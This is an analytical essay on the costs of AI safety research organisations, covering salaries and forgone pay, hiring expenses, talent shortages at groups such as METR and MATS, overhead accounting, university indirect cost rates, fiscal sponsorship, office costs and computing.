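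Suppose two groups each employ ten equally good researchers, all of whom could earn $300,000 elsewhere. One group pays $150,000 each and spends $1.5 million a year on salaries, while the other pays the full $300,000 and spends $3 million. If they produce the same research, the lower-paying group is twice as cost-effective for donors. But if forgone salaries count as a cost, both groups use $3 million of resources a year and are equally efficient.

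A funder still has good reason to prefer the cheap group, because $300,000 hires two people there and one at the other group. The advantage lasts only while the cheap group can find more people willing to take the pay cut. If it can't, and has to offer $300,000 to everyone, its next hire will cost $1.8 million, including raises for the ten people already there. Past cost per researcher can therefore be a bad guide to what a new grant will buy.

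The pay cut may also reduce donations to other charities. If a researcher would otherwise have earned $300,000 and donated $100,000 of it, joining the lower-paying group costs donors' causes $250,000 a year, which is the $150,000 salary plus the $100,000 in lost donations.

Forgone salary is hard to measure. A METR researcher could be giving up anything from nothing to more than three times their salary, depending on the shares they would have received at OpenAI. Some people would also prefer the nonprofit job at equal pay, because they like the work or don't want to help build more capable models, so they give up less than the difference in pay suggests.

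Some employees explicitly donate part of their salary by asking for a pay cut. In *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) described asking a nonprofit employer for a cut of $15,000 a year, which Kaufman later increased to $135,000. Employees avoid tax on the salary they give up this way. *Consider Earning Less* estimated that people in the United States who earn money and then donate it face a tax disadvantage of about 20% to 42%, so $100 of salary might become only $58 to $80 of donations.

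Kaufman nevertheless opposed making such pay cuts a norm, because the best employer for someone's skills is often not the best place for their donations, and because junior staff could feel pressured to take cuts they can't afford. In March 2026 Kaufman went back to full pay to have more choice about where to give.

### Funders that outpay their grantees

The commenter who had worked on both sides complained that funders almost always pay more than the groups they fund. They had been chief economist at the research group IDinsight, sat on the board of the think tank Rethink Priorities, and had seen a steady flow of talented people leave both organisations for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Funders can afford higher salaries because their budgets are less tight, but they should not need to pay more to attract equally good people, because their jobs tend to be more secure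 and, in the commenter's experience, easier and more fun.

Funders mostly defend their pay by comparing it with pay at similar organisations. A consultant for GiveWell identified 97 possible comparisons for its chief executive's pay and found enough information on 65. The base salary was at the 48th percentile and total compensation at the 26th. Anschell said Coefficient Giving likewise checks its pay against pay at other foundations and in jobs with similar responsibility.

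This kind of comparison doesn't answer the complaint, because if foundations in general pay more than their grantees, each can be near the middle of its peer group and still draw staff away from the organisations it supports. A GiveWell employee acknowledged in the same discussion that GiveWell's written pay policy doesn't account for such effects. Many funders' staff give away part of their salaries, but that doesn't answer the complaint either. As Jayachandran pointed out, the employer could pay less and donate the difference itself.

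High pay at a funder does less harm if it attracts people from business rather than from other nonprofits. Another commenter looked at the careers of GiveWell's best-paid staff and judged that most could earn more in the private sector. Jayachandran suggested that funders collect data on the jobs and salaries their staff had before joining and after leaving, which would show whether they recruit mainly from companies or from other nonprofits.

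In technical AI safety, grantmaking jobs can pay less than research jobs, as Open Philanthropy found in its 2023 hiring round. A funder that holds down its grantmakers' pay to avoid luring staff from its grantees may struggle to hire anyone able to judge the research.

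## Why hiring is difficult and what it costs

Even an organisation that pays well has to choose one person from many applicants. Its experienced researchers do much of the choosing and then have to supervise whoever joins. Most of the cost of a hire is staff time. The shortage of experienced people also helps explain why promising applicants can't find posts while employers say they can't fill them.

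### From advertisement to useful work

Hiring work starts before anyone applies. The training programme MATS planned to fill more than 40 full-time posts in a year. According to its job advert, *Recruiting Lead*, MATS wanted a recruiter to write job descriptions, choose where to advertise, screen out unqualified applicants and design interview questions, marking schemes and work tests.

Candidates at METR usually face some combination of a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person work trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and covers their travel and lodging.

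Employers go to this trouble because other evidence about candidates is weak. Even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders (MATS Research, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*). The interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a reference from a researcher they trusted. They found academic references of little use because professors praise all their students.

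Two days is a short time to judge a researcher. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship often failed to show whether someone could work without close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as the longer fellowships. Four weeks at the middle of METR's salary range would cost about $30,000 per candidate, compared with $3,000 for two days. Few people with a job and a family could take four weeks off, so longer trials would also favour junior candidates.

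A successful candidate may still need to relocate and get a visa. METR helps with relocation and sponsors visas, but its 2024 *Head of People* ad warned applicants that sponsorship does not always succeed. For months after starting, the new researcher is learning the codebase and taking up a senior colleague's time.

### An estimate of the cost

Suppose a nonprofit in Berkeley receives 300 applications for one research post and pays salaries similar to METR's. If a technical employee's full cost is double the midpoint of METR's salary range, it comes to about $789,000 a year, or roughly $400 an hour. A recruiter's time costs about half that, judging by the $180,000 to $240,000 METR offered less senior candidates for its head of people job. The hours and fees in the table are assumptions.

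| Step | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, screening and coordination | 100 recruiter hours | $20,000 |
| Take-home tests | 25 candidates paid $400 each, 25 staff hours of marking | $20,000 |
| Interviews | 10 candidates, 45 staff hours | $18,000 |
| Work trials | 3 candidates at $4,500 each for pay and travel, 48 staff hours | $32,700 |
| Visa and relocation | Lawyers, fees and moving costs | $25,000 |
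| Supervision | 5 hours a week for six months | $52,000 |
| Slow start | Half of normal output for three months | $99,000 |
| **Total** | | **$266,700** |

The total is about two thirds of the new researcher's salary. Only $48,500 of it is paid to candidates, lawyers and movers. The rest is the value of research that existing staff didn't do, which the accounts don't record as recruitment.

In this example, each hire takes 248 hours of technical staff time, including supervision. Ten hires a year would therefore take more than one researcher's working year. A team of 25 can manage that, but in a team of five it would be more than a quarter of the researchers' time.

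Failed searches make each hire more expensive. The steps up to the work trial cost about $91,000, and an employer pays for them even if it rejects everyone. If two searches in three end in a hire, these steps cost about $136,000 per hire.

The estimate is most sensitive to how quickly the new person becomes fully productive. If they work at half output for six months instead of three, the cost rises by $99,000. An experienced researcher who contributes fully from the first week eliminates the cost of reduced output and most of the cost of supervision, so employers have a good reason to prefer one even at a much higher salary.

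### Many applicants and empty posts

Junior places are hard to get. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even though 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. Operations and field-building jobs also often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers find that almost none meet their expectations.

These numbers overstate how many people the field turns away, because one person can apply to a dozen programmes. Some fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't be the whole explanation.

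The employers MATS interviewed blamed their difficulty hiring on a lack of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. If an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three people, it has room for 15 juniors. Nobody would have time to supervise a sixteenth, even if the candidate were excellent and a donor offered to pay the salary. Hiring another senior researcher would make room for three more juniors.

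The shortage also makes employers more cautious. A bad hire wastes supervision that they can't replace, so they look for people who need very little of it. That rules out many who would have become good researchers with a year of help. Internal limits on headcount also stopped some larger organisations from growing even when they had the capacity to do so.

Screening also loses good candidates by mistake. Spending six minutes on each of 3,000 applications takes a programme 300 hours. According to second-hand accounts in the review, using language models to read applications did not work very well, except perhaps for rejecting obvious mismatches.

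Employers may also be searching too narrowly. The review argued that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism. A commenter replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades. The reply is persuasive for jobs such as running events or local groups, but less so for deciding which research to support, because a newcomer would first have to learn a lot about AI safety.

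### Who is hard to find

Employers agree more on the need for people who can work independently than on how much experience they should have. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the main gap as people who can lead work themselves and care about the risks of AI. Its interviewees accepted a strong record from outside the field, because few people have spent five years in AI safety.

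*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running leading organisations, who had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. Several thought one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

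The two surveys mostly concern different jobs, so this result can be consistent with MATS's finding that employers want senior people. Someone with two years in government may know enough to help a policy team, while a researcher with two years' experience may still need a supervisor to choose the questions. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey of 38, all help people enter the field, so they gain if readers believe it needs more talent. Their samples are also small and probably overlap. MATS's main finding is still fairly credible, because an organisation that trains mostly junior researchers has little to gain from reporting that employers lack room for them.

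Demand is also moving away from juniors. MATS distinguishes "iterators", who run experiments within an existing research programme, from "connectors", who create new programmes. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS and found that safety teams at frontier labs mainly wanted iterators. Employers still preferred iterators in late 2025, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Senior engineers also got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code.

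Research managers are especially scarce, even though they don't need to be outstanding researchers. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from any industry, but a head of operations usually has to know AI safety as well. The candidates tend to be either committed to the mission but junior, or experienced but uninterested in it. The field is also short of grantmakers, who need much of the same knowledge.

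There is much less evidence on leaders and founders. The review's author had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader, but found no systematic data. Outsiders may not notice a vacancy if a researcher reluctantly takes over as director. None of the programmes that help people start organisations reported a lack of promising founders. The author, who had been in AI safety for only four months, guessed that more founders would help but thought the real shortage might be of support for them.

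### METR's money and its vacancies

In less than a year, METR went from seeking money to struggling to spend it on staff. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. It then received roughly $71 million in commitments in the six months to 14 August 2026, according to its *Updates*. This money was for studying what AI agents can do, tracking AI that improves itself, testing monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

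METR had about 35 employees that summer. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, blamed its hiring problems on a lack of talent and told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, also quotes METR researcher Neev Parikh, who said the shortage limited which questions the team could study, particularly about models' internal reasoning. Parikh would have liked the field to have ten times as many people.

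Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes describing METR as struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, read all the safety claims AI developers were making, and run the assessments that companies and governments requested.

In June, METR had given its donors a more positive account of hiring. Its *Progress Report* (2026) attributed a series of good hires to strong interest from candidates and support from donors. The hires included researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. METR had also moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs.

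Both accounts can be true. A progress report for donors is likely to emphasise successes, and an organisation can hire excellent people without hiring enough of them. The contractors also fit what employers told MATS, since METR had already seen their work and could judge them with much less guesswork.

Barnes's claim that talent was the limit holds at METR's present size, but if METR found enough people to triple in size, it would soon need more money again. At $789,000 per person, 35 staff would cost about $28 million a year, and $71 million would last two and a half years. The money might last longer, because that cost is probably too high for operations staff. With 105 staff, METR would spend about $83 million a year and use up the $71 million in ten months.

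### Moves to and from frontier labs

Frontier labs employ many researchers who might otherwise work at nonprofits, but figures on how many have moved are scarce. In an online discussion about whether METR had taken too many of the field's experienced people, Barnes listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety elsewhere. Nine came from universities or nonprofits and 21 from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

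Barnes expected the list to contain about two mistakes and a similar number of less clear cases. The list was also part of an argument that Anthropic had drained talent from the field far more than METR had. Even so, it suggests that labs take many of their experienced safety staff from one another. The nine may still have been a serious loss, because universities and nonprofits have fewer senior people. If a senior researcher who supervises three juniors leaves, a small group may lose four people's work.

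Nonprofits compete for staff with one another and with funders. Barnes counted only two or three METR employees who had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic named 14 who had long been part of the AI safety community, including Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at the funder Coefficient Giving. They disagreed largely about whether grantmaking, part-time projects and work outside technical research should count. When METR hires someone like Cotra, the funder loses someone who can judge research.

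Some researchers have moved the other way, from AI companies to safety research organisations. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move to METR at about the same time. Both researchers gave the danger of AI as their reason, and METR now lists them among its technical staff.

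Leaving a lab can be expensive even for someone who doesn't care much about salary. Companies usually give staff shares in stages, a process called vesting, and those who leave early lose the rest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI two months before any shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A nonprofit that wants to hire from a lab may do better to wait for a candidate's next vesting date than to raise its offer.

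METR's president, Chris Painter, thought clear regulation might also persuade more lab employees to join, even without shares. A few departures in one unusual summer show that METR can hire some people despite competing lab offers, and that events outside its control may matter as much as its pay. That isn't enough evidence to estimate how many lab employees would join without shares.

### Attempts to widen the supply

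MATS plans at least three intakes a year, each with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, according to its *Program Talent Manager*. Besides stipends, offices and computing, fellows need time from senior researchers, whom employers are short of. If each mentor spends one day a week for 12 weeks on two fellows, the mentoring alone costs about $19,000 per fellow at $400 an hour. At that rate, mentoring 300 fellows a year takes seven and a half working years of senior researchers' time.

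That may be a good investment. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. A mentor's reference also reduces what later employers spend on selection. But MATS is prestigious and attracts people who might have entered the field anyway, so the share who work on AI safety because of the programme is smaller than 80%. Its results are also a poor guide to what a new programme for juniors would achieve now that so many are competing for supervision.

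Mathematicians are a more experienced source of recruits. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute to bring them into AI safety research. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and have 30 to 100 by that September. Senior mathematicians already know how to choose problems and supervise students, but they still have to learn which problems matter for AI safety. If the institute grows that fast, it will have few people to teach them.

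Another approach is to contract researchers from companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered consulting related to machine learning. They assessed employees' LinkedIn profiles with keyword searches and language models, and estimated that the firms had about 1,121 people able to do technical machine learning research (80% interval 252 to 3,165).

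Even that wide range may be too narrow. The researchers tested their method on 585 hand-checked profiles, where it wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people. At the same error rate, the firms' 3.27 million employees would produce around 240,000 false matches. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions about how rare qualified people are. When they tried the method on Anthropic, it found nine machine learning researchers among 2,000 employees.

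The practical test is more convincing. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half of them outside the 403, about a two-month safety project that Coefficient Giving would fund. Twenty applied, and eight completed a three-day trial in July and August 2025. Each supplied the equivalent of two full-time people to adapt a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and build it into existing research code. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed.

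Two companies did the trial for free, and rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour. At those rates, two people working eight-hour days for three days would cost between $2,160 and $16,800. Even at $350 an hour, a full year's work would cost about $665,000, less than the $789,000 for a researcher employed on METR's terms, and the client would avoid recruitment costs.

Consultants do not solve the shortage of senior people, because even very competent firms wanted an outside researcher to set the direction and specify the results. Small firms often lacked spare staff, and large ones wanted bigger contracts. AI agents are increasingly an alternative to consultants for well-specified work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30% to 40% on the same task, but both models date from the summer of 2025 and their successors are far more capable.

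### What mid-career people need besides pay

Experienced people often turn down a job because it may not last. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that they need at least two years of secure funding, a role that their peers will recognise as a step up, and reasonable pay. The essay draws on interviews with senior people in the field but doesn't report how many held each view. Its argument about job security is still plausible, because a 12-month contract is a much bigger risk for someone with children and a mortgage than for a recent graduate.

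Many nonprofits would struggle to promise a new hire two years of funding. MIRI's expected reserves for 2026 and FAR.AI's unrestricted funds at the end of 2024 would each cover well under two years of spending. Redwood has a two-year grant from Coefficient Giving, which puts it in a much better position to hire someone who already has a secure job.

Longer funding also spreads the cost of hiring over more years. If the $266,700 spent on hiring in the example yields one year of work, it adds two thirds of a salary to that year's cost. Over two years it adds one third of a salary a year, and over four years one sixth. A funder that renews grants annually to keep its options open may therefore pay for the same recruitment again when staff leave for more stable jobs.

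The essay suggests that funders could commit for two years and still review progress after six and twelve months. But if a funder can withdraw the money after six months, the employee has only six months of security. A promise of severance pay, or of enough notice to find another job, would make the position more secure.

The essay gives about 50% as a guess at the largest pay cut an experienced person can reasonably accept for similar work. It recommends that organisations either pay higher salaries to make up for missing bonuses and shares, or set up as public benefit companies, which can give staff shares.

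A recognisable career step costs money too. The essay's example is a job with a $2 million budget, at least five staff to manage and a prominent publication to produce. A small group can't offer that job until a funder commits the $2 million, but many funders would want to know first who will lead the work. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers one way around this. It provides up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, which would pay for about a dozen researchers on METR's terms for two years.

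## Administration, offices and university overhead

An organisation that employs researchers also has to run payroll, arrange insurance, file tax returns and provide somewhere to work. Safety nonprofits report spending from 4% to 26% of their budgets on management, and many US universities add 50% or more to a project's direct cost in overhead. These figures are hard to compare because organisations classify the same costs differently.

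### What support spending buys

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies AI risk among several other subjects, spent $3.9 million on management and general costs in 2024, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025). About 74% of that went on pay, payroll taxes and benefits for its own staff. It also spent $200,000 on administering payroll and benefits, $150,000 on human resources services, $73,000 on lawyers, $67,000 on compliance and official filings, $63,000 on insurance and $26,000 on accounting.

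Rent and meals are harder to classify. MIRI treats the rent on its permanent office as a management cost, while Rethink Priorities counted 94% of its facility rentals, mostly hotels and conference centres for retreats and meetings, as programme costs. Both choices are defensible because the spaces had different uses. Redwood once ran a shared office called Constellation, which its tax return listed as a programme, including the talks and meals for other groups that worked there, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group*.

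These choices can change the total substantially at small organisations. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, booked all its legal fees, rent and insurance as programme costs in a tax return republished on Siviq, and so reported only 5% for management. By contrast, Ought, a nonprofit that developed an AI research assistant, booked $759,000 of its $905,000 information technology bill as management in 2023, according to Siviq. That decision affected almost a third of its spending.

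Rethink Priorities' auditor gave special attention to the split of costs between programmes and management, because it rests on estimates of how staff spend their time and some funders and charity raters judge organisations by it. Managers therefore have the freedom and a motive to classify costs as research.

### Why reported shares differ

| Organisation and year | Management share of spending | Share excluding grants to others |
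|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | 26% | 26% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 19% | 23% |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | 13% | 16% |
| Redwood, 2024 | 9% | 10–12% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 4% | 10% |

Grants to other groups explain much of the variation in overhead share. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made $26.7 million in grants in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. A large grant takes little more administration than a small one, so it lowers the overhead share without making the organisation's other work more efficient. In 2024 the institute made $7.3 million in grants, and management made up 9% of its spending, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

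An organisation can also look lean because someone else pays for its office. Redwood spent just $7,932 on premises in 2024, according to Siviq. It had handed Constellation over to a separate charity, along with $250,000 and office improvements worth $430,000. If Redwood's staff still work there at little or no charge, the cost of their desks appears in Constellation's accounts. (The range for Redwood in the table depends on whether its spending total includes the improvements.)

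Overhead as a share of spending can vary widely from year to year, even within one organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about 30% of its budget on management and fundraising in 2022 and 15% in 2023, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). The share rose to 23% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Counting rent as a programme cost would have lowered the 2025 figure to 21%.

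### Does a low share mark a good organisation?

An administrator can raise an organisation's overhead and its research output at the same time. Suppose a group spends $200,000 on each of its ten researchers and another $200,000 on rent and professional fees. The researchers spend 15% of their time on invoices, visas and travel bookings. Hiring an administrator for $120,000 cuts that to 5%.

| | Before | After |
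|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2.20 million | $2.32 million |
| Reported overhead share | 9% | 14% |
| Years of research done | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Cost per year of research | $259,000 | $244,000 |

Spending rises by 5% and research by 12%. An eleventh researcher would have cost $200,000 and added only 0.85 years of research, because they would also have spent time on paperwork.

The reported overhead share rises when it should fall because the group books all its researchers' time as research. If it booked their administrative hours as overhead, the share would start at 23% and fall to 18%. A funder that required a reported share below 10% would keep the group in the worse arrangement.

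The administrator is worth the money only if they free about half a year of research time, or roughly two hours a week per researcher. A second administrator could free at most another half-year, so would probably not be worth hiring. High overhead can also be waste. A funder can learn more by asking how many hours researchers spend on administration than by comparing overhead shares.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025), a three-time SFF recommender, warned that donors who look only at what the next dollar will do penalise organisations that keep costs low or protect their core work. Those organisations have already funded their most important work, so they can't ask donors to save it, as a group that put its best project at risk can.

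### How university overhead works

For federal grants, each US university negotiates an indirect cost rate with the government. The researcher adds up the project's direct costs, such as salaries, students and travel. The university then excludes items the rate doesn't cover, often including large equipment and most of any money passed to another institution. It multiplies the remainder by its rate and adds the result to the budget. Some universities have rates of 60% or more, and any university may use a rate of at least 15%, according to Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*.

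A 50% rate does not take half the grant. If the grant has to cover everything, and the rate applies to all direct costs, then:

direct costs = total grant / (1 + rate)

"A $1 million grant" can also mean $1 million of direct costs, with overhead paid on top. Rock-Torcivia (2026) uses it this way in *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*, calculating that a university would typically get about $600,000 in overhead on such a grant. The table gives both versions.

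| Rate | Researcher's budget from $1 million in total | University's part | Total cost of $1 million in direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 | $1.10 million |
| 15% | $870,000 | $130,000 | $1.15 million |
| 50% | $667,000 | $333,000 | $1.50 million |

A university keeps less of a grant when some costs are excluded from the overhead calculation. For example, if a researcher with a $1 million grant and a 50% overhead rate passes $200,000 to a second university, and the rate applies only to the first $25,000 of that, the first university keeps $275,000 instead of $333,000, although the second may charge its own overhead.

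University overhead rates look higher than nonprofits' overhead shares partly because a rate is a percentage of direct costs, while a share is a percentage of total costs. A 50% rate is equivalent to a 33% share. MIRI's 27% share in 2025 is equivalent to a rate of about 38%, well above what most foundations pay universities.

### What funders allow

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs and bars them from charging overhead on money they pass to others. A request for $110 that includes $10 of overhead is acceptable, but a request for $100 that includes $10 is not, because $10 is about 11% of the $90 in direct costs. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) has the same 10% limit but lets universities charge overhead on the first $25,000 of each subgrant.

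A researcher gets 36% more from a $1 million grant when overhead is set at 10% of direct costs than when it is set at 50%. But the university's costs don't fall when the funder pays less. The University of California's *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery* argues that even the full negotiated rate doesn't cover the cost of supporting research. If the true overhead were 50% of direct costs, a university that accepted $1 million from Coefficient Giving at the 10% rate would have to find $364,000 elsewhere. Philanthropic grants to universities look cheap because someone else bears part of the cost, as with nonprofits whose staff accept low pay.

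Many universities accept a funder's cap on overhead. The University of Utah takes a foundation's lower rate if the foundation publishes it and applies it to every recipient. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) has become stricter. Under a pilot that began in November 2025, foundation grants must include at least 15% for overhead, according to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*. If a funder pays less, FAS accepts the grant only if it can recover the shortfall elsewhere, for example by charging part of a professor's normal salary to the project. On a $1 million grant with a 10% overhead rate, the shortfall would be up to about $45,000. A funder's cap can therefore turn overhead into direct costs without leaving more money for research.

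### The dispute over federal rates

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced a 15% cap on the indirect cost rate it would pay any grantee, which it expected to save $4 billion a year. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation announced similar caps. Courts blocked them all, and an appeals court ruled unanimously against the NIH in January 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. The government did not take that case to the Supreme Court by the April deadline. In August a judge ordered it to pay a university association's legal fees in the Defense Department case (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's legal fees*).

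The White House budget office tried a less direct approach in May 2026. Its proposed rule would keep negotiated rates but tell agencies to prefer institutions with low ones, "all else being equal", and would stop grants from covering some costs, such as journal subscriptions, as Zhang explained. According to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026), Congress barred the office from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026. In mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026).

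The dispute directly affects few AI safety groups, because most of their money is philanthropic, but those few include university teams with federal awards. If a team's $1.5 million from AI Forge has to cover overhead, a 50% rate leaves $1 million for the work and a 15% rate leaves about $1.3 million. The indirect effect could be larger, because universities that lose federal overhead payments will find it harder to subsidise foundation grants, and more of them may copy Harvard's minimum.

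### Administration for a small group

A new group can set up its own charity, which gives it full control but also makes it responsible for payroll, insurance and tax filings. It can pay others to do some of this work. *Announcing SparkWell*, which introduced a sponsorship programme, discusses how a fiscal sponsor differs from Impact Ops, which sells operations support to groups that have their own legal entity or have decided to create one.

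A group with a fiscal sponsor becomes a project of an existing charity. The sponsor receives the grants, employs the staff, applies for their work visas and usually does the bookkeeping, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, typically takes 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, according to its *FAQs*. Convergence Analysis, a research group that also sponsors projects, charges about 7% of a project's spending and wants each project to spend at least $100,000 a year, according to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. If a project closes with money unspent, a fee on revenue costs more than a fee on spending at the same rate.

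If running its own charity would cost a group $150,000 a year for an administrator, accountants, lawyers and insurance, a sponsor charging 7% of the group's budget would be cheaper until that budget reached about $2.1 million a year. The break-even budget would be $3 million at 5% and $1.5 million at 10%. These figures slightly overstate the sponsor's advantage, since Convergence leaves recruitment, management and fundraising to the project, and somebody has to be paid to do them.

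The group also gives up control. At Superbloom, another sponsor, the project's staff become employees of the sponsor, which owns what they create unless otherwise agreed in writing, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026). Some sponsors supervise projects closely and others leave them largely alone, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), so a founder needs to compare contracts as well as fees. Sponsorship can be temporary. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund before it became a charity that October, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

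University groups can also use the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity founded to help them by hiring people and buying things outside the university's own system. This can save a lot of money if the university charges 50% overhead, because a programmer who costs $100,000 then requires a $150,000 grant. Under Coefficient Giving's cap on overhead, the same programmer requires only $110,000, and the charity has its own costs. The main benefit for a group with such a cap is avoiding slow university hiring and purchasing.

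### Offices and location

Safety researchers from different groups share several offices in Berkeley, including Constellation and one run by FAR.AI. Constellation spent $2.8 million in 2023 and had 13 employees, according to Cause IQ. According to Zvi, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley, needs about $3 million a year and covers part of this by renting out the campus.

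Shared offices seldom publish their fees, but MIRI's accounts give some idea of what sharing can save. MIRI collected $243,975 in office-sharing fees in 2025, about half its rent. The London Initiative for Safe AI set up a similar office for several safety groups. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers the people it funds workspace in San Francisco and Berlin, typically alongside $30,000 to $100,000, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. It strongly prefers applicants who will work there in person and considers requests for funding without workspace only in exceptional cases, because it thinks most of the value comes from contact between members.

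Remote work saves less on premises than one might expect. Rethink Priorities employs people remotely and has no lease longer than a year, but in 2024 it spent $723,000 on short-term venues and $913,000 on travel, together about 10% of its spending excluding grants to others. MIRI's rent and travel came to 8% of its spending in 2025, before deducting fees from its tenants. The comparison is rough because some of Rethink Priorities' travel was probably for research or events that an office wouldn't have replaced.

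An organisation can save more on pay than on rent by hiring in places where salaries are lower. MIRI spends eight times as much on salaries as on rent, so paying salaries 12.5% lower would save as much as giving up its office. The employer saves this money only if it adjusts pay to location, as FAR.AI does, and if the people it wants don't also have offers from Berkeley employers.

CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool, England, houses about 20 people who are doing research, changing careers or starting projects, at roughly half the cost of London or San Francisco, according to CEEALAR (2025). Its 2026 budget of £270,000 works out at £13,500 per place. It also reported a funding gap of £330,000, which it described as about 90% of its budget; that would imply around £18,000 per place. Both figures are far below the £45,505 starting salary at the Alan Turing Institute, though a place at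 CEEALAR isn't a job.

CEEALAR argues that living with residents lets its staff judge them better than an application form would, so it can take chances on people without credentials. It also cites the organisers of a machine learning bootcamp who met there, one of whom later cofounded the training organisation ML4Good. Its claim that residents became 106% more productive is weaker evidence, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done elsewhere. In late 2025 the centre had about four months of funding left and needed £30,000 to repair a roof at risk of collapse.

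Residents in Blackpool have plenty of peers to talk to but few senior researchers, whose time juniors most lack. A cheap site therefore suits someone who already knows what to work on better than someone who needs a supervisor. If a researcher cost an employer $400,000 a year in Berkeley and $300,000 elsewhere, Berkeley would be worth the extra money only if being there made the researcher at least a third more productive. METR evidently values in-person contact, since it wants technical staff in the office at least three days a week, but no published study measures the effect of such contact on AI safety research.

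## Computing, model access and security

For groups that train models or test AI agents, computing can cost almost as much as staff. Some of this computing does not appear in their accounts because AI companies provide it for free. Groups that study unreleased models also have to keep them secret, which takes specialist staff and some of the researchers' time.

### Why needs differ so much

A theorist or policy researcher can do most of the job with a laptop and a chatbot subscription. MIRI's office expenses in 2025 came to 8 cents for every dollar of salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. Even if all of that had been for computing, it would amount to $16,000 a year for a researcher who costs $200,000 to employ.

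Researchers who run experiments have to pay for computing each time they test an idea. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, they have to train the model, usually several times because results vary by chance. FAR.AI spent about $1.9 million on technology in 2024, or 85 cents for every dollar of staff pay. If it had about 30 staff that year, that was roughly $63,000 per employee, and more per researcher. Some of that money will have gone to ordinary software.

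Testing AI agents is expensive because an agent that works for hours reads and writes a lot of text, and the company that runs the model charges for all of it. If the agent also runs its own experiments, the tester pays for those too. In one study of this kind, METR (2026) spent up to $10,000 on a single run.

Careful people can do some experiments very cheaply. The same study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors, who set 25 records between them, had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. Contributors commonly test ideas on a single graphics processor (GPU) and rent a full machine with eight only for the final runs. But the model takes less than two minutes to train, so these costs are a poor guide to the cost of research on large models.

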